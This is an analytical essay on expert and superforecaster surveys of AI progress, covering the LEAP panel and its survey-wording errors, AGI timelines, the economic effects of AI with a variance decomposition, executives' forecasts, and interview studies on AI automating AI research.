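The second person thinks the rapid scenario is almost impossible but expects a quarter of the panel to believe it has happened. The third thinks it is fairly likely but doubts that the other panellists would acknowledge that it had happened.

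Yarrow Bouchard, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, spotted the error, and the blogger titotal explained it there in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*. titotal found a third version of the question in one of the paper's footnotes, which described it as the probability that panellists would choose a given scenario. titotal argued that if the researchers could confuse the three versions, many respondents probably had too, especially as the scenario descriptions ran to more than three pages. One superforecaster on the panel admitted that he had confused them.

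The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the paper and the post that announced the panel. Both now report that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose "rapid". This wording matches the question but may not match the answers, since some people probably gave their own probability for "rapid" and others the share of votes they expected it to get.

FRI asked about votes so that it could score the forecasts. In 2030 people may still disagree about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the panel's answers. Ezra Karger, one of the paper's authors, also told titotal that the paper's five main findings each rest on several pieces of evidence, so the error has little effect on them. titotal accepted this, but thought FRI should also have asked directly for the probability of each scenario, which most readers wanted to know even though FRI could not score the answers.

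Bouchard had two other objections. One was that the words "best matching" had been left out. In 2030 panellists will have to choose the closest of the three scenarios even if none fits well, so a world slightly nearer to "rapid" than to "moderate" would count as rapid even if AI had done only some of the things on the list. FRI accepted this point quickly.

The other objection was that the slowest scenario still assumes considerable progress. In it, household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, though more slowly than most people and with occasional help. Bouchard thinks even this is very unlikely by the end of 2030, and suspects that offering it as the lowest option raised people's expectations. Bouchard cites the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users expect a reliable, general household robot in mid-2032. This evidence is fairly weak, because a robot that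 sometimes needs help is easier to build. But Murphy and colleagues describe the slow scenario as a plateau near current capabilities, which is hard to reconcile with robots that load dishwashers. Describing the results differently does not solve this problem. FRI could measure the effect on expectations by giving a random half of the panel a fourth scenario with less progress.

FRI's summaries have since drawn criticism again. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment objects that FRI's post on Wave 5 made superforecasters look more bullish about AI's forecasting ability than the full report did. The company keeps the list of superforecasters, so it has an interest in the comparison.

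### The chance that most panellists will agree AGI exists

In Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, FRI asked about AGI in two steps. Panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panellists would agree that AGI exists. They then assumed that this would happen and gave the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

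- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

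It is easy to read the experts' answer as an even chance of AGI by 2050, but that date leaves out the 20% chance that most panellists never agree before 2100. Multiplying the two answers gives a rough overall probability:

| By | Assuming agreement before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

On these figures, the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. They are approximate, because the two medians may come from different people.

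This question is clearer than the one about the three scenarios because panellists gave the probability of a single event, a majority vote. Their answers still mix beliefs about AI with beliefs about the panel. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 might answer 2045 because they think most experts will take ten years to admit it. It's also unclear who the panellists would be in 2050, as FRI has promised only three years of surveys. A footnote in the post also gives a different definition, the first year in which a commercial system outperforms the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

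The 2050 date is eight years later than the HLMI date in the latest ESPAI round, even though HLMI covers every task and is in most ways a harder standard. The panel includes economists and policy researchers, but they gave much the same answers as computer scientists in the early waves, so they may not explain the gap. The questions also differ, since ESPAI respondents judge only feasibility, while LEAP panellists had to imagine a product on sale that a majority of experts accept as AGI.

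Murphy and colleagues had used the 23% figure as part of their evidence that experts expect slower progress than the heads of AI companies, who spoke of human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. The Wave 8 answers are better evidence for that conclusion, since experts there put the chance of AGI by 2039 at only about 20%.

### The same people nine months later

In Wave 8, FRI also repeated a question from Wave 1 for the first time. The question used the Technological Richter Scale, on which the statistician Nate Silver ranks inventions by their effect on society. Credit cards are a level 7 technology ("of the decade"), electricity is level 8 ("of the century"), agriculture is level 9 ("of the millennium"), and the rise of humans is level 10. Panellists divided 100% probability among the levels that AI might reach by 2040, which gives each person's expected level. For example, 40%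 on level 7, 40% on level 8 and 20% on level 9 gives an expected level of 7.8.

The averages for people who answered both times were:

| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

"Technology of the century" was already the experts' most common choice for the likeliest outcome, and the share who chose it rose from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century".

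Asking the same people again showed that 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, while 11% lowered it by more than one. Surveys of two different groups could have shown only that the averages rose a little. Some of these individual changes are probably noise, because people rarely give the same answer to a difficult question twice. FRI could estimate how much is noise by asking some panellists again after two weeks, when little would have happened to change their minds.

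Researchers can also use a panel to connect one person's answers to different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers Wave 9, in which panellists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity. FRI's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers Wave 10, on the possible benefits of AI, such as longer lives. As the short-term questions resolve, FRI will be able to check whether the people who forecast them well are more or less worried than the rest. It found no such connection in the XPT, but LEAP should provide many more resolved questions.

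### Drop-out and learning from being asked

As in the MIT Delphi study, drop-out can change the results without anyone changing their mind. If half of 100 experts expect AI to reach level 7 and the other half expect level 9, the average is 8. If 20 of those who expect level 7 drop out, the average rises to 8.25, a larger increase than the real experts showed between Wave 1 and Wave 8.

FRI avoids this by comparing only people who answered both Wave 1 and Wave 8, of whom 264 were experts or superforecasters. This leaves out about a third of the 399 experts and superforecasters who had completed at least one of the first three waves. The early losses were the largest. The number of experts who completed a survey fell by 23% between the first two waves, and by only 4% between the next two.

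Those who stayed may also have changed their minds differently from those who left. For example, experts who decide that AI is overrated may have less patience for a monthly survey about it, so the panel would lose people whose forecasts had fallen. The weights for age, education and affiliation would not correct this. FRI has the Wave 1 answers of those who left, so it can check whether they started with different views, but not how their views changed afterwards.

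Taking part in a panel can change people's answers, an effect survey researchers call panel conditioning. An expert who completed all eight waves at the early pace would have spent about six hours thinking about AI forecasts, with background data supplied each time. Panellists can also compare their forecasts with other people's once FRI publishes the results. This practice and feedback may well make them better forecasters, but it makes them less typical of the experts they are supposed to represent. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge another drawback, that people who read the same background material are less independent of one another, so averaging their forecasts cancels out fewer errors.

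Conditioning might explain part of the change in Wave 8. The gap between superforecasters and experts narrowed from 0.36 levels to 0.17, and the superforecasters could have seen by then that the experts' forecasts were higher. But the experts' average also rose, away from the superforecasters' earlier average, so the two groups did not simply move toward each other. The public also took the surveys, though they spent less time on each, and their average hardly changed. Nine months of AI news therefore seems more likely to have caused most of the increase. FRI could test this by inviting new experts from the same lists and asking new and existing panelists the same question in the same month. If the new experts gave similar answers, drop-out and conditioning probably did not distort the result much.

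## Separating views on AI progress from views on its economic effects

An economist who expects AI to add little to growth may think that AI will improve slowly, or that even very capable AI will take decades to change the economy. A growth forecast alone can't show which. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) separated the two beliefs by asking people to forecast the American economy, first without any conditions and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress. They also asked how likely each pace of progress was.

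### Who answered and what they assumed

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 (3%) completed the survey. After removing those who did not meet their criteria, they had 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies and 25 researchers on AI policy. They also surveyed 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. In most results they combine the company employees and policy researchers as "AI experts".

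Only two of the economists who took part came from the researchers' list of well-known economists, and 42% had fewer than 1,000 citations, although the Forecasting Research Institute's post of the same title, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, calls them "leading". They were also younger and more often European than the full group invited, so Karger and colleagues gave more weight to the underrepresented groups.

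The three scenarios resemble those in LEAP, but respondents gave each one a probability instead of predicting its share of a panel's votes. The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people by the end of 2030. They don't specify how many businesses use it, so respondents had to rely on their own assumptions about how quickly companies adopt new technology.

### Modest growth even with rapid progress

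These are each group's median forecasts, except for the first row, which gives averages. Labour force participation is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid progress | 14% | 16% | 13% | 18% |
| Yearly growth, 2025–29 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
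| Yearly growth, 2025–29, if rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Yearly growth, 2045–49 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Yearly growth, 2045–49, if rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Participation, 2030 | 61.0% | 61.1% | 62.0% | 62.0% |
| Participation, 2030, if rapid | 59.1% | 60.0% | 59.0% | 60.6% |
| Participation, 2050 | 58.3% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
| Participation, 2050, if rapid | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |

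Economists put the chance of moderate or rapid AI progress at 61%, yet they forecast economic growth barely above the 2.4% of the previous five years. Their most common written explanation was slow and uneven adoption, citing the decades between the arrival of electricity or personal computers and a measurable rise in productivity. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

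Labor force participation would probably fall even if AI progressed slowly. In that case, economists expected it to be 59.2% in 2050, about four points higher than with rapid progress. In today's population, four points is about 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million lost jobs. They warn that a world with rapid AI progress may also differ from one with slow progress in other ways, so AI may not account for the whole difference.

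The 55% also depends on the weighting, which corrected for who replied by counting some economists 13 times as much as others. Without it, the median for 2050 with rapid progress was 58%. That three-point difference is nearly as large as the gap between the forecasts for slow and rapid progress.

### Checking that the forecasts fit together

A person's unconditional forecast should equal the average of their three conditional forecasts, weighted by how likely they think each scenario is. On average, economists gave slow progress 38.6%, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%. Their median growth forecasts for 2025–29 were 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3%. Together these imply

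0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.6% + 0.140 × 3.3% = 2.5%,

which matches the unconditional forecast they gave. The match didn't have to be this close, because the rule holds exactly only for one person's mean forecasts, and these are medians taken across many people.

Karger and colleagues checked each person's answers for inconsistencies and let the experts and superforecasters revise them. They then removed any forecast whose unconditional answer was still higher or lower than all three conditional ones, since a consistent person's would fall within their range. The main growth results include 64 of the 69 economists but only 261 of the 401 members of the public, whom the researchers had not asked to revise their answers. The checks changed the group medians only slightly. For example, the economists' median growth forecast under rapid progress went from 3.5% to 3.3%.

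The researchers also compared each unconditional forecast with the weighted average, but they flagged it only if the gap was more than five times the forecast. For a participation forecast of 61%, the gap would have to exceed 305 percentage points, which is impossible. If the appendix gives this formula correctly, the test was almost useless. For example, someone could give rapid progress a 95% chance and expect 6% growth with it and 2% with slow progress. Those answers imply an unconditional forecast of nearly 6%, but a forecast of 2.1% would still pass both tests.

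### Splitting the variance into four parts

Karger and colleagues measured how much of the spread in the forecasts came from disagreement about AI and how much from disagreement about the economy. Their measure of spread was the variance, the average squared distance from the mean.

In an invented example, two economists, Ana and Ben, both expect 2% growth without rapid AI progress and 6% with it, but Ana gives rapid progress a 10% chance and Ben gives it 50%. Their unconditional forecasts are therefore 2.4% and 4.0%. Two other economists, Cora and Dev, both give rapid progress a 20% chance. Cora expects 2% growth without it and 3% with it, while Dev expects 3% and 7%, so their unconditional forecasts are 2.2% and 3.8%. The forecasts in each pair differ by 1.6 points, but Ana and Ben disagree only about how likely rapid AI progress is, while Cora and Dev disagree only about its economic effects.

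Suppose also that all four would still be unsure about growth if they knew which scenario would happen, with a variance of 1. The total variance for each pair then has four parts:

- Personal uncertainty about effects is 1 for both pairs.
- Disagreement about effects is 0 for Ana and Ben. Cora's and Dev's forecasts have a variance of 0.25 without rapid progress (2% and 3%) and 4 with it (3% and 7%). Weighting these by 80% and 20% gives 1.
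- Personal uncertainty about progress arises because neither person in a pair knows which scenario will happen. For Ana and Ben, rapid progress adds 4 points to growth, so this part is 4² × 0.1 × 0.9 = 1.44 for Ana and 4² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 4 for Ben, or 2.72 on average. For Cora and Dev, rapid progress adds 2.5 points on average, which gives 2.5² × 0.2 × 0.8 = 1.
- Disagreement about progress is 0 for Cora and Dev. Ana's 10% and Ben's 50% are each 0.2 away from their average of 30%, which gives 4² × 0.2² = 0.64.

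The last column shows the result for the real economists' forecasts of growth in 2025–29:

| Share of variance | Ana and Ben | Cora and Dev | Real economists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal uncertainty about effects | 23% | 33% | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about effects | 0% | 33% | 16.1% |
| Personal uncertainty about progress | 62% | 33% | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about progress | 15% | 0% | 0.3% |

Most of the variance comes from economists being unsure of their own forecasts. About 98% of the variance due to disagreement comes from different views on AI's economic effects rather than on AI progress. For participation in 2050, disagreement about effects accounts for 40% of the variance among economists and 62% among AI experts, while disagreement about progress accounts for less than 1% in both groups.

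Karger and colleagues present this as evidence against the economist Tom Cunningham's 2025 argument that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve.

### How far the result can be trusted

Economists disagree about AI despite the 0.3% figure. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. This disagreement has little effect on their growth forecasts because they think rapid progress would add only about one percentage point to growth. If Ana and Ben expected it to add one point instead of four, their disagreement about progress would contribute a sixteenth as much variance. Among people who expect AI to cause explosive growth, the same spread of probabilities would affect forecasts far more, so Cunningham could still be right about the wider debate.

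The researchers also had to combine slow and moderate progress into one scenario, because they had asked for a full range of growth forecasts in only two cases, one with no conditions and one assuming rapid progress. Disagreement about whether progress will be slow or moderate therefore counts as disagreement about economic effects. This probably doesn't change the result for 2025–29. Even if half the economists were certain of slow progress and the other half of moderate progress, the 0.6-point difference between their median growth forecasts would account for only about 4% of the total variance.

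The problem is more serious for 2050. The scenarios describe AI in 2030, and two economists who expect the same progress until then may expect very different AI by 2050. The calculation also counts this difference as disagreement about economic effects, although it is disagreement about AI progress. The 2050 results are therefore much weaker evidence against Cunningham than those for 2025–29.

People may also have imagined different things when they read the same scenario. Karger and colleagues think this mattered little, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics. For each outcome, the researchers also excluded between 11% and 21% of economists (slightly fewer according to an appendix) because their answers did not imply a possible forecast for slow or moderate progress.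 This can happen when someone gives a narrow range without assuming any scenario but expects rapid progress to change the outcome a great deal. Excluding these economists may have made disagreement about progress look less important than it is.

### What the economists' models have in common

At least for the next few years, economists seem to disagree mostly about what happens once AI is capable: how quickly businesses adopt it, whether new jobs replace old ones, and how governments respond. In the XPT's conditional questions, specialists and superforecasters remained far apart on the risk of extinction even when both assumed that AGI would arrive, which suggests that their disagreement is also mostly about what happens afterwards.

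Some economists' answers to different questions also together suggest a distinct model of how AI affects the economy. About a quarter expected growth of at least 5% a year in 2025–29 if AI progresses rapidly. Their median forecast for labor force participation in 2050 in that scenario was 46.6%, compared with 58% among the others. They apparently expect AI to raise output by replacing a large share of workers, whereas the others expect it to replace fewer workers and raise output less.

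LEAP panellists took a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. The median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice as high as in the main survey, but again forecast growth of 2.5% in 2025–29. The higher probability and unchanged forecast are consistent, because an extra ten points of probability on a scenario that adds about one point to growth should raise the forecast by only 0.1 points. LEAP's computer scientists expected 5% growth with rapid progress, compared with 3% among its economists, though opinions varied widely within both groups. The professions may differ more about the effects of AI than their answers to LEAP's earlier questions suggested.

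The survey form prominently displayed past growth, which may also have influenced everyone's model. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have stayed too close to this historical data. They could test this by hiding the chart from a random half of respondents.

In LEAP's first three waves, Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the variation in forecasts across all questions that allowed a range, and individuals' own uncertainty accounted for the other 49%. In the economists' growth forecasts for 2025–29, disagreement accounts for only about 16%. The subject probably explains much of the difference. Forecasters know that the American economy usually grows by 2 or 3% a year, but they have no such history for the share of new drug sales that will come from drugs discovered with AI. A quarter of LEAP's experts expected this share to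 be over half in 2040, and another quarter expected it to be below 10%.

### What executives say about their own companies

The heads of AI companies have publicly predicted much larger effects than the economists in the survey, who expected unemployment of 5% in 2030, or 6% with rapid AI progress. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has suggested that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within five years, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, expects "whole classes of jobs" to disappear. Jamie Dimon, who runs the bank JPMorgan Chase, has also said that AI will eliminate jobs, though selling AI is not his company's main business.

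Executives give much smaller estimates when researchers ask about their own companies. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80% of firms reported no impact from AI on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Over the next three years, executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and to cut employment by 0.7%. About two-thirds of the employment cut would come from hiring fewer people, according to *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

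American executives expected a larger cut of 1.2%, but about 3,000 American employees, surveyed separately, expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5%. Executives are probably better informed about the next three years because they decide how many people to hire, although neither group can know what AI will be able to do by then.

Amodei described what could happen to the whole economy in five years, while the surveyed executives gave their expectations for their own companies over three. Their answers can leave out jobs lost at competitors, and the surveys can't include companies that don't exist yet. Still, if employment across the American economy fell by 1.2% and everyone affected became unemployed, the unemployment rate would rise by only about one percentage point.

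The heads of AI companies have commercial reasons to predict large effects. Investors pay more for a company they expect to transform the economy, and when company heads warn that AI will replace workers, they also tell employers that the product can do the work. Their inside knowledge of unreleased models still makes their forecasts more credible, but it is mostly about what AI can do. It is less useful for predicting how quickly hospitals or law firms will adopt AI, which is the kind of question economists disagree about most.

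Executives outside AI companies know more about adoption in their own companies and less about future models. They may have reasons to hide planned job cuts from the public, but they have less reason to mislead researchers who publish only averages. Their answers are therefore good evidence of what companies currently plan, but weaker evidence of what those companies would do if AI suddenly became much more capable.

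The AI experts in Karger and colleagues' survey, about half of whom worked at AI companies, also gave much lower forecasts than the companies' leaders. Assuming rapid AI progress, their median forecast for yearly economic growth in 2025–29 was 3.7%, and they typically gave only a 10% chance of growth above 6.5%. Employees may be more cautious than their bosses, or may speak more cautiously when they aren't being interviewed in public. But only 27 of the roughly 2,000 company employees invited are in the sample, and they may not be typical of their colleagues.

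In September 2026, Jones, Sacher and colleagues published a model of AI's economic effects through the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030 and a tenth of a point to unemployment. In their extreme scenario, growth reaches 15% a year. These are not forecasts, but the model's explicit assumptions show one reason why 15% is so far from the economists' 3.3%. The extreme scenario assumes that AI will be doing almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, whereas the rapid scenario in the economists' survey specifies only what AI would be able to do.

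## Interviewing 25 researchers about AI that automates AI research

Many predictions about AI depend on whether AI will speed up AI research. ESPAI respondents estimated the chance that AI-run research would make technological progress much faster, but their answers don't show which part of the argument they doubted. LEAP panellists explain their forecasts in writing, but nobody follows up if an explanation skips a step, whereas an interviewer can ask about it.

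In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) report 25 interviews from August and September 2025. The interviews covered AI that automates AI research and a possible "intelligence explosion", in which AI builds better AI, which builds still better AI, and so on.

### The participants and the questions

Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 (14%) agreed to take part. They found seven through a literature search for terms such as "recursive self-improvement" and eight through workshops at machine-learning conferences. The other ten came from professional contacts and referral sampling, in which participants recommend others. The interviewer asked for people who had thought deeply about the subject or might disagree. Many of the contacts came from ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, an AI safety training programme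 that also funded the study.

Seven of the 25 participants worked at frontier companies, the study's term for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Another four used to work at one. Nine were academics, including five doctoral students. Three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and had three parts. Participants first described how they expected AI to speed up AI research. They then said whether companies would release such systems and whether their colleagues discussed the subject. The last part covered risks and remedies, including "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response if crossed. The interviews were semi-structured, meaning the interviewer had a list of core questions but could follow up on the answers. After a prediction, the interviewer often asked what evidence would change the participant's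 mind, a direct way to look for a crux.

The interviewer defined each technical term when it first came up. AI systems that automate AI research were those "able to meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models". Field and colleagues chose this over a stricter definition because they did not want to steer participants towards one scenario. The stricter definition required AI that could replace any remote researcher at a leading company. But coding assistants arguably already met the looser definition, so participants may have had very different systems in mind.

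### From transcript to theme

Researchers usually analyse interviews by qualitative coding. They mark passages that express the same idea with a short label, called a code, and then group related codes into themes. Field developed the codes from the transcripts rather than starting with a fixed list.

For example, Participant 18, a doctoral student, predicted that companies would not release their best models, partly because competitors could distil them, which means training a cheaper model on a stronger one's output. Field and colleagues coded this argument under security and the spread of capabilities, a code they found in six transcripts, and placed the code in a theme of arguments that companies will keep such models internal. But Participant 18 also expected companies to distil their own models and serve customers the cheaper versions. Field and colleagues quote this longer answer elsewhere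 as evidence that companies have options besides keeping a model internal or releasing it publicly.

Field and colleagues used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to classify participants by position for the paper's four figures. They gave it each transcript in a separate session so that one participant's answers could not influence how it classified another's. In an example prompt, they ask it to extract quotations, choose a category and note whether the participant stated the position explicitly.

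Twenty participants gave clear answers about whether companies would release their models. Ten expected companies to keep models internal, four expected public release, and six gave a mixed answer. But the paper's abstract reports that 17 of the 25 expected advanced systems to be increasingly reserved for internal use by companies or governments. Even if all six mixed answers count as internal, the total is only 16. The 17 may come from Field's own reading or from a broader question, but the paper doesn't explain it. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), an essay about the study, gives only the breakdown of the 20 answers, which is the safer result to use.

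A second reader might have sorted the answers differently. Suppose a person classified the same 20 transcripts, also put 10, 6 and 4 people into the three categories, and agreed with Claude on 15 of them. Two readers who sorted at random in these proportions would agree 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

(0.75 − 0.38) ÷ (1 − 0.38) = 0.60.

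A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Field and colleagues have no kappa for the codes because Field developed them alone. They also report no check of Claude's classifications against a person's.

Other interview studies have used more checks. For *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026), four researchers worked out the themes together over several rounds of discussion. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) stopped interviewing after 20 participants, when two more interviews had produced no major new findings, and then asked participants whether its interpretations were accurate. Field and colleagues let participants review their quotes before publication, which can catch misquotations but not misclassifications.

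### Redrawing one answer as causal steps

Seventeen participants described a similar path, in which AI first helps researchers write code, then takes over parts of their research, and finally runs whole projects. Participant 1, a scientist at a frontier company, expected companies to first get "a model that's really good at coding". Such a model would be "almost already very good at ML R&D", and would become superhuman at machine-learning research after perhaps "a little bit of actual work".

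This is part of an implicit model, and writing it as separate steps makes its assumptions easier to see. The first three steps below come from that answer and the last two from other remarks by Participant 1. The argument needs these assumptions, but they don't appear in the quoted remarks.

| Step | Unstated assumption |
|---|---|
| 1. AI becomes very good at coding | Training on code keeps working, for example because computers can check the results |
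| 2. It is then almost a good AI researcher | Research is mostly coding, or skill at choosing experiments comes with skill at coding |
| 3. A little more work makes it superhuman | Developers can train good judgement about research ideas |
| 4. Human time no longer limits progress | Nothing else, such as computing power, becomes the limit instead |
| 5. AI improves itself very quickly | New improvements don't become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them |

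Participant 1 partly filled the gap at step 3 by saying elsewhere that a model must first be able to evaluate its own answers. This is a reason to read a whole transcript before concluding that someone has overlooked an assumption.

Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often thought that ideas would be harder to automate. This matters most at step 2. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) had interviewed eight AI researchers. One thought that an AI able to run well-defined experiments would automate 60% of their working time. If that work took no time and the rest took as long as before, the researcher's projects would go 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 times as fast. If AI only made that work five times as fast, projects would go about 1.9 times as fast. Large speedups require AI to do much of the remaining 40% too.

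Participant 17, a doctoral student, doubted step 3 because most research ideas are mediocre, a few are extremely valuable, and even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell which are which. But this participant expected AI to find significantly more efficient ways to train models within one or two years. Calling the participant a "sceptic" would hide that the doubt was only about ideas that change the whole field.

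Evidence from the following year supports parts of both views. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that in some situations AI systems are better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will work. This weakens the objection to step 3, though predicting the results of ordinary experiments is easier than recognising an idea that will change the field. The paper also reports that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days, so even step 1 is unfinished.

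CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that new data may not settle such disagreements, because experts make different assumptions about how AI research works. For example, someone who doubts only step 4 could watch AI take over all the coding at a company and still not expect an explosion.

### Risks and the divide between companies and universities

Twenty of the 25 participants named automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Sixteen were sceptical of explosive growth because of technical constraints, so at least 11 held both views. The two are compatible, since a person can doubt that something will happen and still think it would be very dangerous. Participants also worried about automated research that falls well short of explosive growth.

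The most common worry, raised in 18 transcripts, was that faster AI research would amplify every other risk. In 17, participants feared that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it. Concentration of power came up in only six, although the paper's abstract lists it among the most frequent concerns.

Participants at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvement. Academics more often saw major obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough. According to Field, 12 of the 21 people who clearly addressed this question expected existing trends to continue until AI could match human researchers.

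Participants offered several explanations for the divide. People who believe in the technology are more likely to join the companies, where they see progress first-hand, and the companies have reasons to exaggerate that progress to investors. Academics work in a culture that rewards criticism, and they remember earlier promises about AI that weren't kept. Company researchers' views deserve extra weight if first-hand experience explains the divide, but not if self-selection or commercial pressure does. The four participants who had left the companies had also seen progress from the inside, and their views were mixed. But four people are too few to settle the question, and some may have left because they had doubts.

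The divide may also come partly from recruitment. Field and colleagues contacted authors who had criticised or defended the idea of an intelligence explosion, and deliberately included contrarians. If the critics came mostly from universities and the believers from companies, the sample would exaggerate the difference between academics and company researchers. LEAP, which had a much larger panel, found that forecasts of AI progress differed little between professions, though it asked about more specific developments.

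### Bottlenecks and pace in two earlier studies

Owen's interviews for the research organisation Epoch AI were mostly about which parts of researchers' work AI could automate within five years. Two participants expected AI to take over a large share of this work, four expected better assistants but little full automation, and two expected only modest help. All eight thought AI would automate coding and debugging sooner than forming hypotheses or interpreting results.

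Owen also showed participants two tests under development, one on implementing an experiment and one on fixing a bug. Six thought that AI able to do these tasks would significantly speed up AI research. The two who disagreed were also the most pessimistic about automation. They may have expected the same improvements in AI as the others but thought them less useful. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey similarly agreed more about AI progress than about its effects.

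For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), Jared Leibowich, Nikola Jurkovic and Tom Davidson asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to assume that AI had automated all the work. In the scenario, 30 AI copies replace each employee and think 30 times as fast, giving the company 900 times as much mental labour. Computing power for experiments grows only at its usual rate.

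The five thought that AI progress might become 2 to 20 times as fast. Most said the main limit was the time needed to run experiments. The scenario probably encouraged this answer, since it multiplied labour by 900 and held the growth of computing power fixed. Some participants objected that a company with so much labour would use it to obtain more computing power.

Three of the five estimated how long it would take to make both three and ten years' worth of ordinary progress. Subtracting one answer from the other shows whether they expected progress to speed up or slow down:

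| | First 3 years' worth | Next 7 years' worth |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher 1 | 2 years | 2–3 years |
| Researcher 4 | 0.3 years | 2.7–3.7 years |
| Researcher 5 | 1 year | At most 1 year |

Researcher 4 expected progress to be ten times as fast at first and then only two or three times as fast, as if the easy improvements would soon run out. Researcher 5 expected it to be three times as fast at first and then at least seven times. The overall range of 2 to 20 does not show this disagreement about whether the speedup would shrink or grow. The estimates are rough, and Forethought warns that the participants came from the interviewers' own networks and best represent people who already expected fairly rapid progress.

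### Leading questions and what the counts mean

The interviewer's questions may also have shaped some of the 2025 study's results. The interviewer asked whether participants saw ways that automated AI research could significantly amplify other risks. The most common worry, found in 18 transcripts, was that it would. Some of these participants may have raised the worry unprompted, but the count doesn't separate them from those who agreed with the interviewer's suggestion.

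Another question described a feedback loop in which AI systems produce research that makes them better researchers. The interviewer also asked about *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research becomes fully automated and superintelligence follows within a year. By the time participants discussed risks, they had spent much of the interview imagining an intelligence explosion, although they could disagree, and the interviewer explicitly invited scepticism about such an explosion in one question.

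The counts also differ from survey percentages, because they show only how many participants mentioned a point, whereas everyone who gets a survey question can agree or disagree with it. Eleven participants mentioned computing power as a limit, but the other 14 did not necessarily think it unimportant. Conversations took different directions, and some people may not have thought of it.

Twenty of the 25 participants considered automated research one of the most serious risks, but this share can't be generalised to all AI researchers. Even if the sample had been random, the range of uncertainty would be about 60% to 90%. Fifteen participants came from literature searches and workshops chosen for their relevance, and the rest came from contacts and referrals, partly through an AI safety programme. Asking for people who might disagree makes referrals more varied, but participants can recommend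 only people they know. As in ESPAI, those who declined may also have had different views. Field and colleagues do not claim that their results show a consensus among researchers.

### Causes missing from the questionnaires

Interviews are most useful for finding causes that a survey's organisers had not thought of. ESPAI's question about what drives AI progress lists five inputs, including funding and computing costs. One of Owen's participants described a factor missing from that list, which is how well researchers understand their own experiments. Researchers who write the code for a new experiment see every decision it involves, and they need this knowledge to work out later why something went wrong. If AI writes the code, the experiment may start sooner, but researchers may take longer to understand it.

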